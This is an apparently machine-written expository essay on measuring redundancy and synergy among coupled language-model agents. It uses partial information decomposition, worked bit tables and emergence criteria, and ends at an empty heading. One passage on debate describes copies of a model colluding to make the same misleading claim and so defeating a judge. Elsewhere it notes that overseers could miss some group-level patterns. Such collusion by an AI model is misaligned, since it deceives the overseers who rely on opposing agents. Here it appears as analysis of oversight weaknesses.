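# Redundant and synergistic information as a test of integration among coupled language-model agents

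## Coupled agents and the three kinds of information they can carry

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions step by step, such as reading files and messages, writing text and operating other software. Companies and researchers often run several agents at once on a single model. For example, two agents might review the same code, each marking every file as pass or fail and able to read the other's comments. If their verdicts agree nine times in ten over a month, the two agents may form one integrated system, whose behaviour depends on both of them jointly, or they may just be recording the same opinion twice.

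Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method for separating these cases. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced it as a general tool for systems of several interacting variables, and neuroscientists have since applied it to brain recordings. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that AI researchers need it whenever they describe a group of agents as more than the sum of its parts.

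### What copies share and where they differ

Copies are running agents that use the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to an input. Two copies may also share a context, which is the text the model reads before it answers, or a memory, such as a file they both write to.

The two agents can have different prompts. One reviewer may have instructions to look for security holes, and the other for slow code. Their histories can also differ, because after an hour each has read different files. Even copies with identical prompts can write different answers, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A small early difference can then grow because each copy reads its own earlier output.

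Agents are coupled when they affect one another's later behaviour through messages, a shared memory or a shared environment. Two uncoupled copies of a model that answer the same question on separate machines will often agree because they have the same weights and receive the same input. Coupling does not require identical weights. The two code reviewers are both copies and coupled, so their agreement is hard to interpret. It could come from their shared weights, from one agent repeating the other's comments, or from work that neither could have done alone.

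### Measuring information in bits

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

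I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once an observer knows Y. Suppose the reviewers pass and fail files equally often. If agent 2 always repeats agent 1's verdict, their verdicts have 1 bit of mutual information. If each agent decides by flipping its own coin, the verdicts have no mutual information. If the agents agree nine times in ten, knowing agent 1's verdict leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about agent 2's, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

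Conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Y), is the mutual information between X1 and X2 for an observer who already knows Y. If a supervisor sends one random bit to both agents and each reports it, the two reports have 1 bit of mutual information. An observer who already knows the supervisor's bit learns nothing about one report from the other, so the conditional mutual information is zero. Knowing a third variable can also increase mutual information. Two separate coin flips have no mutual information, but an observer who knows whether the coins match can infer one result from the other, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

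### Why correlation is not enough

The reviewers pass and fail work equally often and agree in nine cases of ten, so their verdicts have a correlation coefficient of 0.8. This high correlation is compatible with two quite different relations between the agents and the outcome of their work.

Suppose the review software publishes agent 1's verdict as the official result. Agent 1's record then gives the full bit of information about the result, and agent 2's record gives 0.53 bits, all of which are already in agent 1's record. Now suppose the software also alerts a human whenever the two verdicts differ. Neither verdict alone gives any information about alerts, because alerts are as frequent after a pass as after a fail, but the two verdicts together determine every alert. The two records and their correlation of 0.8 are the same in both cases.

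Correlation also misses what two elements contribute in combination. In neuroscience, the standard measure of functional connectivity is the correlation between the activity of two brain regions over time. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues observe in *Unravelling consciousness and brain function* that this correlation is highest when one element simply copies the other, so it reflects how similar the regions are. An engineer who ranks pairs of agents by correlation will find the pairs that repeat each other but overlook a pair whose uncorrelated outputs jointly determine a result.

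### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

The decomposition requires choosing two sources, X1 and X2, which carry the information, and a target, Y, which the information is about. Here the sources are the recorded behaviour of two agents. Riedl and Rosas give a group's performance as one possible target. Another is the joint state of both agents one step later, in which case the decomposition describes how the pair's present behaviour carries information about its next state. The same two logs can carry redundant information about one target and synergistic information about another, as the published verdicts and the alerts illustrate.

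Redundancy is information about the target that each source carries on its own. Unique information is carried by one source and not the other. Synergy is information available only from the sources taken together. In human vision, the part of a scene that both eyes see provides redundant information, the strip at each side that only one eye sees provides unique information, and depth perception is synergistic because it needs both eyes. Luppi and colleagues define redundant information as what remains when either source is lost, and synergistic information as what disappears when any source is lost. This distinction has a practical meaning for a team of agents, because an operator can switch an agent off.

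Two sources and a target yield three equations:

I(X1;Y) = Red + Un1

I(X2;Y) = Red + Un2

I(X1,X2;Y) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn

Each source alone provides the redundant information and its own unique information. Synergy appears only in the last equation, where an observer has both sources. The three left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, computable from the joint probabilities. The right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so the three equations do not uniquely determine them.

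Two examples show that the equations do not determine the redundancy. In a *mixed pair*, both agents hold a common random bit, each also holds a private random bit, and the target is the common bit plus a bit recording whether the private bits differ. In a *divided pair*, each agent holds one private random bit, and the target is the list of both. The left-hand sides of the equations are the same for both pairs, since each agent alone carries 1 bit of information about the target and the two together carry 2 bits. Any redundancy r between 0 and 1 satisfies the equations, with 1 − r bits of unique information for each agent and r bits of synergy. Intuitively, r should be 1 for the mixed pair and 0 for the divided pair.

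Researchers must therefore define one of the four parts separately. They usually choose a redundancy function, which is a formula for Red, and find the other three parts by subtraction. For each possible outcome of the target, Williams and Beer find the smallest amount of information that any source gives about that outcome, then average these amounts over all outcomes. Other researchers have proposed competing functions, which give different results for cases such as the divided pair.

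### Two tables worked in full

In some simple systems, the equations determine the amount of each kind of information, provided that no amount is negative. In the COPY system, for example, both agents hold the same random bit, and that bit is the target.

| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The target has an entropy of 1 bit. Either source alone removes all of it, so I(X1;Y) = I(X2;Y) = 1, and both sources together cannot remove more, so I(X1,X2;Y) = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves Un2 + Syn = 0, which makes both of them zero. The second equation then gives Red = 1, and the first gives Un1 = 0, so all the information in COPY is redundant.

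The XOR system takes its name from the logical operation "exclusive or". The agents hold two independent random bits, and the target is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| X1 | X2 | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

If X1 = 0, only the top two rows are possible, and Y is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Y is also equally likely to be 0 or 1 if X1 = 1. So I(X1;Y) = 0, and by symmetry I(X2;Y) = 0. The two bits together determine Y, so I(X1,X2;Y) = 1. The first two equations imply that Red, Un1 and Un2 are all zero, and the third then gives Syn = 1.

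The same steps work for the code reviewers. Their records carry 0.53 bits of redundant information about the published verdict, 0.47 bits unique to agent 1, and no synergy. The only information they carry about the alerts is 0.47 bits of synergy.

Real logs will seldom contain only one kind of information. Williams and Beer work through a small system that contains all three, which can be recast as code review. A fault lies in module A, in module B or nowhere, each with probability one third. Agent 1 checks only A, agent 2 checks only B, and each reports whether it found the fault. Together the reports always identify which of the three cases holds, which gives log2 3, or 1.585 bits, of information. Each report alone gives 0.918 bits. By Williams and Beer's redundancy function, 0.585 bits are redundant, since either report leaves at most two of the three possibilities. Each agent has 0.333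 bits of unique information, because only agent 1 can confirm a fault in A by itself and only agent 2 can confirm one in B. The remaining 0.333 bits are synergy, because it takes both reports to establish that there is no fault.

### The balance between redundancy and synergy

One combination of the four unknowns does not depend on any redundancy function. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third cancels the unique parts:

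I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y) = Red − Syn

The chain rule of information theory states that two variables together give what the first gives, plus what the second adds once the first is known: I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1). Putting this into the line above yields

Red − Syn = I(X2;Y) − I(X2;Y|X1)

The chain rule also applies to the information that X2 carries about X1 and Y together, and the order in which an observer learns X1 and Y makes no difference to the total:

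I(X2;Y) + I(X1;X2|Y) = I(X1;X2) + I(X2;Y|X1)

Moving one term to each side turns the balance into a statement about the two agents:

**Red − Syn = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Y)**

I(X1;X2) measures how far the agents' records depend on each other, which a correlation analysis captures. I(X1;X2|Y) can't be computed without the target. For the code reviewers, I(X1;X2) is 0.53 bits whatever the target. An observer who knows the published verdict already knows agent 1's record, so the conditional term is zero and the balance is +0.53. An observer who knows whether an alert occurred can infer either verdict from the other, so the conditional term is 1 bit and the balance is −0.47. COPY gives 1 − 0 = +1 and XOR gives 0 − 1 = −1, matching the values in *Partial Information Decomposition*, a documentation page for the information-theory software library dit.

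If no part of the decomposition is negative, then under any redundancy function a balance of +0.53 guarantees at least 0.53 bits of redundancy, and a balance of −0.47 guarantees at least 0.47 bits of synergy. If two agents' records are statistically independent, I(X1;X2) is zero, so the balance cannot be positive, which means redundancy cannot exceed synergy.

The balance does not show how much redundancy and how much synergy are present. In the fault-finding example it is +0.252, which looks like plain redundancy, although a third of a bit is synergistic. It is zero for both the mixed pair and the divided pair, although the mixed pair, on the intuitive reading, has one bit of each and the divided pair has neither. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, give this as the reason to measure the parts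 separately, but concede that doing so brings problems of definition and scale. With more agents, even the sign no longer distinguishes redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer compare two systems with three sources each. In the first, every source holds the target bit, so the information is purely redundant. In the second, the sources are independent bits and the target is their joint parity (whether their sum is odd or even), so the information is purely synergistic. The three-source version of the balance is +1 for both.

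### Integration as oneness and as cooperation

Neuroscientists long pictured integration as a single scale, running from every element behaving independently to every element synchronising with every other. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* points out that this picture predates the mathematical distinction between redundancy and synergy. On such a scale, two agents that issue identical verdicts would count as perfectly integrated.

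Luppi and colleagues distinguish two meanings of integration, "having the same information", which is redundancy, and "combining information", which is synergy. Riedl and Rosas call these "integration-as-oneness" and "integration-as-cooperation", in a scheme adapted from an earlier review by Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), *Information decomposition and the informational architecture of the brain*. COPY has only oneness, XOR has only cooperation, and the mixed pair has both, so the two are separate quantities and not the ends of one scale.

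People disagree about which of the two to call "integration" partly because they disagree about what makes a whole. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) uses the example of a brain made of two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth to raise the question of whether such a brain would have a single conscious experience. It argues that the brain should score zero for integration because there is no place where the information "comes together". Someone who cares about oneness could reply that the hemispheres affect each other at every step and always will. The hemispheres are coupled on either view, so the disagreement is over whether mutual influence is enough for integration.

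Unique information belongs to neither sense. If one code reviewer reads only the payment files, the other reads only the login files, and the final report lists both sets of findings, the pair covers more files than either agent alone but does not combine what they found. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) call this "mere aggregation of independent signals" in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*.

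## The argument that shared weights give redundancy and integration needs synergy

Riedl and Rosas set a condition for synergy, which they call the differentiation requirement. The parts of a system must either do different jobs or be "modularized by context", because cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can supply only redundant information. Applied to agents that run one model, this gives a short argument:

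1. Agents with the same weights carry the same information, so together they supply only redundancy.
2. A group of agents is integrated only if its members carry synergistic information.
3. A group of copies is therefore not integrated unless something other than the weights makes its members differ.

The first premise is true in the extreme case where two agents always produce identical output. An observer who has one output then learns nothing from the other, so I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) for every target Y and there is no synergy. But this proof applies equally to two different models that happen to produce identical output, and real copies seldom produce identical output.

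### What the weights contribute

In a log of agents that all run one model, the weights never change, so their entropy is zero and they have no mutual information with any other variable. Suppose that one copy translates letters while another debugs code for an unrelated customer, and that the software draws random numbers separately for each. Nothing that varies in one copy's work is connected to what varies in the other's, so their outputs are statistically independent, and redundancy cannot exceed synergy for any target.

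The weights do vary in data pooled from several models. Suppose half of the pairs in a data set run model A, the other half run model B, and each model has a recognisable style. One agent's style then reveals which model its partner runs, so the shared weights account for 1 bit of mutual information. That bit disappears when the analyst examines each model's pairs separately.

Philosophers face a similar question when they ask which entity, if any, would count as a mind when one model conducts thousands of conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses David Chalmers's objections to choosing the model itself, which are that it does not change during a conversation and that it behaves very differently in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin find more promise in the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, because the links within a conversation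 are dense. When Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches the 101st fragment of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate channels from the previous 100 fragments, and each channel carries a list of 128 numbers. No such channels run between two separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin also treat as serious candidates two views on which the persona that a model adopts helps to determine the individual.

### Shared input produces redundancy

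Let Y be everything that two agents both receive, such as the text of a task. Suppose that the agents do not communicate and that their random draws are independent. Once Y is fixed, nothing links their outputs:

p(x1,x2|y) = p(x1|y) p(x2|y)

I(X1;X2|Y) is therefore zero, and the balance between redundancy and synergy becomes

**Red − Syn = I(X1;X2) − 0 ≥ 0**

Redundancy about the shared input is at least as large as synergy, and the excess is the mutual information between the two outputs.

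For example, let Y be a single fair bit, such as whether a test run passed, and let two copies independently report it, each correctly nine times in ten. One report gives 0.53 bits about the test and both give 0.74. The reports agree 82 per cent of the time and have 0.32 bits of mutual information, which equals the redundancy minus the synergy. By Williams and Beer's redundancy function, 0.53 bits are redundant and 0.21 are synergistic. The synergy arises because the second report adds information even though it comes from a copy. Two matching reports are right 98.8 per cent of the time, while two conflicting reports leave a pass and a fail equally likely. So copies with the same input can supply synergy as well as redundancy, as long as random sampling sometimes makes them disagree.

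The derivation does not depend on the weights, so it also holds for two different models. The weights affect only the amount of redundancy. Suppose that each file in a project has a security hole with probability one half and, independently, a slow loop with probability one half. Two copies with the same prompt may both flag only the holes. Their reports then have 1 bit of mutual information, and redundancy exceeds synergy by 1 bit. If two different models are used, and one flags holes while the other flags loops, the excess is zero. Changing one copy's prompt could have the same effect, and experiments are needed to measure how much real copies overlap.

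Redundancy can also be evidence of a common source. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two variables depend on each other, either one influences the other or something else influences both. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (Steudel and Ay, 2010) extends this principle to larger groups. If three agents each pass half of all files and their verdicts have a joint entropy below 1.5 bits, some source must have influenced all three agents, not just pairs of them. That source may be one of the agents. The theorem also gives a minimum for the entropy of such sources, which is 1 bit if the three verdicts are always identical. The weights have an entropy of zero, so they cannot be the source.

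A little redundancy can arise without any shared input. Suppose that a software release goes ahead only if two agents both approve it, and that the agents check unrelated things and each approve half the time. Either agent's refusal rules out a release, so the agents are partly redundant about the outcome although their verdicts are independent. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) calls this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the rule that turns the verdicts into an outcome, and observes that all methods of decomposition find some of it in this example. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) distinguishes it from source redundancy, which is already visible in the mutual information between the sources. The paper finds that mechanistic redundancy is matched by an equal amount of synergy, so it cannot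 make total redundancy larger than total synergy. In the release example, one verdict gives 0.31 bits about the outcome and both give 0.81, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits.

### Shared context and shared memory

If every run in the log starts with the same shared context, that context is a constant, like the weights, and adds no mutual information. If the context changes from run to run, for example because the copies receive a new task every morning, it is a shared input and the derivation applies.

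Unlike shared weights, shared memory is something the agents write to, so one agent's output becomes part of the other's input. The outputs can then depend on each other even when the task is known. This means I(X1;X2|Y) can be greater than zero, and synergy can exceed redundancy.

Suppose the task contains one secret bit. Agent 1 ignores it and writes a random bit to the shared file. Agent 2 reads the file and encrypts the secret by outputting 1 if the random bit differs from it and 0 if they match. Either agent's output alone reveals nothing about the secret, but the two together determine it, so the pair's information about it is purely synergistic. If agent 1 had instead reported the secret and agent 2 had repeated it, the information would have been purely redundant. Riedl and Rosas list "highly coupled" parts, along with cloned and synchronised ones, as parts that can give only redundancy.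 The encrypting pair is tightly coupled but gives no redundancy, so coupling must be distinguished from synchrony.

### Copies that each hold half of a key

Copies can produce pure synergy without communicating. Suppose someone splits a 128-bit secret key between two copies with identical weights and the same instruction, which is to repeat their part when asked. The person gives the first copy a random 128-bit string and gives the second the bitwise XOR of that string and the key. Each string looks random and gives no information about the key on its own, but together they give all 128 bits. If the person instead gave one copy the first 64 bits of the key and the other the last 64, the synergy would not be pure, because each copy would just know a different part of the key, as in the divided pair.

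Cryptographers call this technique secret sharing. *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) uses it to test information decompositions, because in a perfect scheme every group of holders can either reconstruct the secret or knows nothing about it. Rauh proves that any redundancy function that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms must assign the whole secret to a single part of the decomposition. When two holders need both shares to reconstruct the secret, that part is synergy, so this counterexample holds for any of these functions.

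Another scheme in the same paper lets any two of three holders recover a secret bit s. Given random bits r1, r2 and r3, copy A holds r1 and r2 XOR s, copy B holds r2 and r3 XOR s, and copy C holds r3 and r1 XOR s. Each pair has one random bit both in plain form and XORed with s, which is enough to recover s. No single copy carries any information about s, yet an operator can switch off any one of them without losing s. The information is synergistic within each pair and redundant across pairs, so synergy need not make a larger team fragile.

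Riedl and Rosas can fairly reply that the two halves of a key are two contexts, so these copies are "modularized by context" and meet the differentiation requirement. But then the weights hardly matter to the argument. Agents give only redundancy if their outputs duplicate each other, whatever models they run, and changing one random string in one agent's prompt can be enough to end the duplication.

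### Strangers who can open a safe

The second premise is that synergy is necessary for integration. Using synergy as a test also requires inferring from synergy in a log that the group is integrated, and that inference fails if the analyst may choose any target.

Two strangers in different cities each flip a coin, and a locksmith builds a safe that opens only if the coins differ. This is the XOR system again, so the coins have 1 bit of synergy about whether the safe opens, but few people would say that the strangers form an integrated whole. The synergy was there even before the locksmith built the safe, because the XOR of two bits is well defined whether or not anyone computes it.

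The amount of synergy also depends more on the target than on the agents. Steudel and Ay compute two different targets from the same set of independent fair bits. If ten agents each hold one bit, there is 1 bit of synergy about whether the sum of the bits is odd or even, and 9 bits about the list that compares every agent's bit with every other's. Steudel and Ay conclude that common sources can be inferred from a large redundancy, but that apparently nothing similar can be inferred from synergy.

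The problem remains if the target is an action by a member of the group. Another of their examples can be adapted to three agents, where each pair sees a coin flip that the third does not. Each agent reports whether its two coins match. Any two reports are independent, but together they determine the third. Two agents' reports therefore have 1 bit of synergy about the third agent's report, although no agent has influenced another.

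### The group's own future as the target

Riedl and Rosas avoid arbitrary targets by looking at how the system changes over time. They treat emergence as information about the future of the whole that one cannot trace to the present state of its parts. For two agents, a suitable target is then their joint state one step later, (X1′,X2′). The safe is not part of this state, so it is excluded.

If the two strangers do not affect each other and have no common influences, their information about their joint future is the sum of what each carries about its own:

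I(X1,X2;X1′,X2′) = I(X1;X1′) + I(X2;X2′)

The balance between redundancy and synergy is then exactly zero. If both strangers flip a fresh coin at every step, all the terms, including synergy, are zero. But if each stranger flips once and remembers the result, each carries 1 bit about the joint future and together they carry 2 bits, as in the divided pair. Williams and Beer's function gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy here. So two people who have never met would pass the test just by having memories, unless the analyst chooses a redundancy function that gives zero for this case.

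Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, avoid this result with interventions. They set each part of the system to an independent random state and compute how much the parts jointly determine about the next state. They then subtract what each part determines alone and count the remainder as synergy. The strangers score 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The method assumes that independent sources have no redundancy. This assumption is disputed, and other methods do find redundancy in the release example.

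Synergy about the group's own future is still not sufficient for integration. Suppose agent 2 outputs a random bit at every step, and agent 1 outputs 1 if the two agents' previous outputs differed and 0 if they matched. Neither present output alone helps to predict the next pair, but together they determine agent 1's next output, which gives 1 bit of synergy. Now suppose a long sequence is generated in advance by the same rule, and each agent reads its outputs from this script. The log has the same statistics, including the bit of synergy, but neither agent affects the other. If an experimenter changes one of agent 2's outputs, agent 1's next output changes in the live system but not in the scripted one. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy in observed data does not establish synergy under intervention, and Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of prediction-based causal methods, which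 cannot exclude a hidden common cause.

The parts can also depend on each other when there is no synergy about their joint future. If agent 1 follows the same rule as before but agent 2 keeps its bit instead of drawing a new one, agent 1's next output still depends on both bits jointly, and the pair has 1 bit of synergy about that output. However, their joint next state determines both present bits. Each agent alone therefore carries 1 bit about that state and the two together carry 2, so the method of Yang and colleagues gives a synergy of zero. An analyst who measured synergy only about the joint future would miss the dependence, which is clear from agent 1's future alone.

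Synergy is therefore a sign of integration, and its strength as evidence depends on the target and on what else could explain the synergy. Riedl and Rosas rank the evidence for claims about synergy on a ladder with five rungs: detecting it, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. A positive value computed from a log is on the lowest rung. They place a guessing game played by groups of agents on the third, because the experimenter assigned the agents' prompts at random. If integration means oneness, the second premise, that integration needs synergy, is false, because two agents that mirror each other at every step have oneness but no synergy.

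### Copies that only interventions can tell apart

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) begins with the problem of telling exact copies apart. Two exact copies have the same contents, so no measurement of those contents can distinguish them. Changing one copy, however, alters that copy's future and may leave the other's unchanged. Doubrovinski concludes that a definition of an individual needs interventions as well as information.

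The proof uses cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule. It compares two systems, each a row of cells that hold two bits apiece. In the first system, nothing ever changes. In the second, the first bit of each cell stays where it is and the second bit moves one cell to the right at every step. Both systems start with two copies of the same pattern of first bits, one to the left of the other, and with every second bit set to 0. Moving zeros around changes nothing, so the two systems have identical histories. But if an experimenter alters the second bits of the left-hand copy, the change eventually reaches the right-hand copy in the second system and never does in the first. A pattern q cells long can pass on about q bits in this way.

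Knowing which interventions have an effect is also not enough. Doubrovinski describes two further systems in which a pattern travels to the right. One carries any altered contents along intact, and the other reduces them to a single bit per cell. The two systems have the same history, and the same interventions make a difference in the same places, so only measuring how much information arrives can distinguish them.

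On this account, two histories belong to one individual if enough of a change to one passes into the other, directly or through intermediaries. This criterion does not depend on whether the information is redundant or synergistic. If agent 2 repeats whatever agent 1 writes, every change to agent 1's text reaches agent 2 in full, so the two would count as one individual even though their outputs are wholly redundant. The strangers with the safe would count as two individuals, despite their synergy. However, the definitions are for deterministic systems, so they apply to a language-model agent only if someone fixes its random draws.

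Doubrovinski's criterion tests whether influence passes between the agents in the mirrored pair, while synergy measures whether that influence combines information. An investigator who wants to know how far an error in one copy could spread needs Doubrovinski's criterion, and synergy alone could badly mislead them.

### Groups that act as one agent

A group can also count as a whole because it pursues a goal. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) attribute agency to a group when treating it as a single rational agent predicts what it does. They compare a detailed causal model of the members with a simpler model in which one agent stands for the group. An intervention on the members must also lead to the same outcome as the corresponding intervention on the single agent.

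Their first example is a learning system with two parts. A critic is trained to predict the reward for each action accurately, and an actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims to maximise the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the combined system behaves as one agent that does.

A second example simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. It tests how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicts pollution levels after the citizens' preferences are altered. The baseline always predicts the outcome for unaltered preferences. The one-agent model's error was 88.6 per cent below the baseline's when each country adopted the median of its citizens' choices, and 95.0 per cent below under a payment scheme that gives citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly.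 When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3 per cent above the baseline's. Collective agency is thus a matter of degree and depends on the rule that combines the members' choices.

A shared goal is not always enough to make two agents act as one. Suppose two agents each receive 2 points if they both choose A, 1 point if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each agent only picks its best reply to the other, they can stay at B forever, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would pick A. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a pair reasoning this way may fail to form a collective agent despite sharing a goal, but succeed if one agent chooses first and expects the other to adapt.

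A group can have synergy without meeting this criterion, or meet it without having synergy. The strangers have synergy, but their coin flips respond to nothing, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that members whose policies never respond to their circumstances cannot form a collective agent in any substantial sense. In a country where all citizens want exactly the same thing, the citizens' votes are entirely redundant, yet one agent with those preferences perfectly predicts the country's decisions, even if a random citizen makes them. A group of copies with the same prompt and the same goal could resemble that country.

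The difference matters for safety methods that rely on agents opposing each other, such as debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers so that a judge can find the truth. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that debate could fail if the debaters formed a collective agent with some other aim. Two copies of a model could undermine a debate by making the same misleading claim, which an analyst looking only for synergy would record as harmless repetition.

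## Measures of emergence and individuality built on the decomposition

Riedl and Rosas take their idea of emergence from *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020). Philosophers often describe an emergent property as one that depends entirely on a system's parts yet has effects they do not account for, which sounds contradictory. Rosas and colleagues remove the contradiction by distinguishing the parts taken together from the parts taken one at a time. The states of all the agents together always predict the future at least as well as any summary of those states, but a summary can predict something that no single agent's state predicts.

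### When a macro signal is emergent

A macro signal V is a variable computed from the states of all the agents, such as the number of reviewers who passed a file. It is emergent if it carries unique information about the group's next state, meaning information that no single agent carries. Analysts can make the definition stricter by requiring information that no group of two agents carries, or no group of three, and so on.

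There are too many possible macro signals to test them all, but Rosas and colleagues prove that a group has an emergent signal exactly when its members' present states have synergy about their joint next state. No signal can carry more unique information than this synergy, so they call it the group's emergence capacity.

Suppose ten agents each output a bit at every step. Each bit looks like a fresh coin flip, but the parity of the ten bits never changes. The group's present state therefore carries 1 bit of information about its next state, and no single agent's bit provides any of it. The emergence capacity is 1 bit, and the parity is an emergent signal. An analyst with only nine of the ten logs would find none of this information, because the missing bit is as likely to make the parity odd as even.

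All ten logs together do not help predict any single agent's next bit. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, because the parity predicts its own next value but not any agent's next bit. If the parity instead determined agent 1's next bit, they would call it downward causation. Emergence capacity is the sum of these two kinds of synergy. An overseer who used the group's logs to predict each agent in turn would notice downward causation but miss causal decoupling.

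Riedl and Rosas describe a common shortcut of computing the emergence capacity of every pair of agents and taking the median. In the parity example the median is zero, because the bits of any two agents are unrelated to that pair's next bits. But for ten unconnected agents who each remember one coin flip, the median is 1 bit under Williams and Beer's redundancy function, because every two of them form a divided pair. The shortcut therefore scores these agents higher than a group with a collective pattern.

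### The practical criterion in three groups of ten

Direct estimates of emergence capacity need a great deal of data. Ten agents with one bit each have 1,024 joint states, and therefore over a million possible transitions. Rosas and colleagues propose a practical criterion that uses only two variables at a time, although the analyst must choose a macro signal in advance. If V′ is the signal's next value, the criterion is

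**Ψ = I(V;V′) − [I(X1;V′) + … + I(Xn;V′)]**

A positive value is meant to be sufficient for emergence. Single agents may carry some of the information that V carries about its own future, but that overlap cannot exceed the sum in brackets. If V carries more information than the sum, the excess must be information that no agent carries alone.

A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the sum counts information once for each agent that carries it, while the first term counts it at most once. If g agents and V all carry the same information, it contributes (1 − g) times its size to Ψ. This weight is +1 for synergy (g = 0), 0 for information that only one agent has, and −9 for information that ten agents have.

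Three groups illustrate the problem. In the locked group, all ten agents hold the same random bit and never change it. The parity group is the one described above. In the mixed group, each agent holds one bit that behaves as in the locked group and another that behaves as in the parity group.

| Group | Macro signal | I(V;V′) | Sum over the agents | Ψ | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | The common bit | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 |
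| Parity | The parity | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Mixed | The common bit and the parity | 2 | 10 | −8 | 1 |

The mixed group has as much synergy as the parity group but scores nearly as low as the locked group. It would also score +1 if the macro signal were the parity alone, but only an analyst who already suspected the parity would choose that signal. Copies of one model that all have the same task in memory may well resemble the mixed group, so a negative score is weak evidence that they lack synergy.

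A positive score is also not enough to show integration, because uncoupled agents can get one too. The parity of the ten strangers' coins never changes, and no single coin predicts it, so the strangers score +1, the same as the parity group. Choosing another redundancy function would not change this result, because Ψ does not use one. The groups differ in their members' own memories. Each stranger's present bit fully predicts that stranger's next bit, whereas in the parity group a member's present bit does not predict its next bit at all. To show that agents are integrated, an analyst would therefore have to compare them with uncoupled agents that have equally good memories.

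Rosas and colleagues tested the criterion on a well-known simulation of flocking. Ten birds steer towards the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions, and the macro signal is the flock's centre of mass. Ψ was positive when the birds had a moderate tendency to avoid collisions. When this tendency was strong, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. Without it, the birds circled together and the centre was easy to predict, but Ψ was negative because the individual birds carried so much of the same information.

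### Adding the redundancy back

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct the criterion for this repeated counting. If all n agents carry the same information, Ψ subtracts it n times when once would be enough. The first correction is therefore

**Ψ1 = Ψ + (n − 1) × Red(all n agents)**

The locked group now scores −9 + 9 = 0, the parity group stays at +1, and the mixed group scores −8 + 9 = +1. Each score equals that group's synergy.

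This correction can fail if a single agent shares no information with the others. If nine agents keep a common bit and the tenth outputs noise, Ψ is 1 − 9 = −8, and the first correction adds nothing because no information is common to all ten. A second correction adds back what each set of nine agents has in common, with an adjustment for what all ten share, and brings the score to 0. Sas and colleagues continue the series down to pairs of agents and prove that the complete series equals the synergy. For ten agents, it has 1,013 redundancy terms.

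Unlike Ψ, the corrected versions require a redundancy function. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information, which sets the redundancy equal to the smallest amount of information that any one agent carries about the target. With this function, the complete series simplifies to

**I(V;V′) − the largest of I(X1;V′), …, I(Xn;V′)**

A macro signal then counts as emergent whenever it predicts its own future better than any single agent does. This criterion is easy to meet. The average of ten noisy thermometers in one room would pass, since averaging reduces noise. The ten strangers would score 9 bits if the macro signal were the full list of their coins, because the list carries 10 bits about its own future and each stranger carries 1. Minimum mutual information treats these separate bits as one shared bit because they are the same size.

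This weakness affects the interpretation of the results. In new runs of the flocking simulation, the first correction raised the circling flock's score from −1.39 to 0.66 and the moderate flock's from 0.63 to 0.78. With the complete series, the circling flock scored higher than the moderate one. Sas and colleagues also analysed recordings of six schools of ten sweetfish in a shallow tank. The average score was −0.01 before correction and 0.98 after the first correction, which they interpret as emergence that redundancy had hidden. But a school's centre of mass is an average of ten positions, so it could predict itself better than any one fish does simply because averaging reduces noise. The fish probably do coordinate, but the corrected score is poor evidence of it.

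### Splitting the future as well as the past

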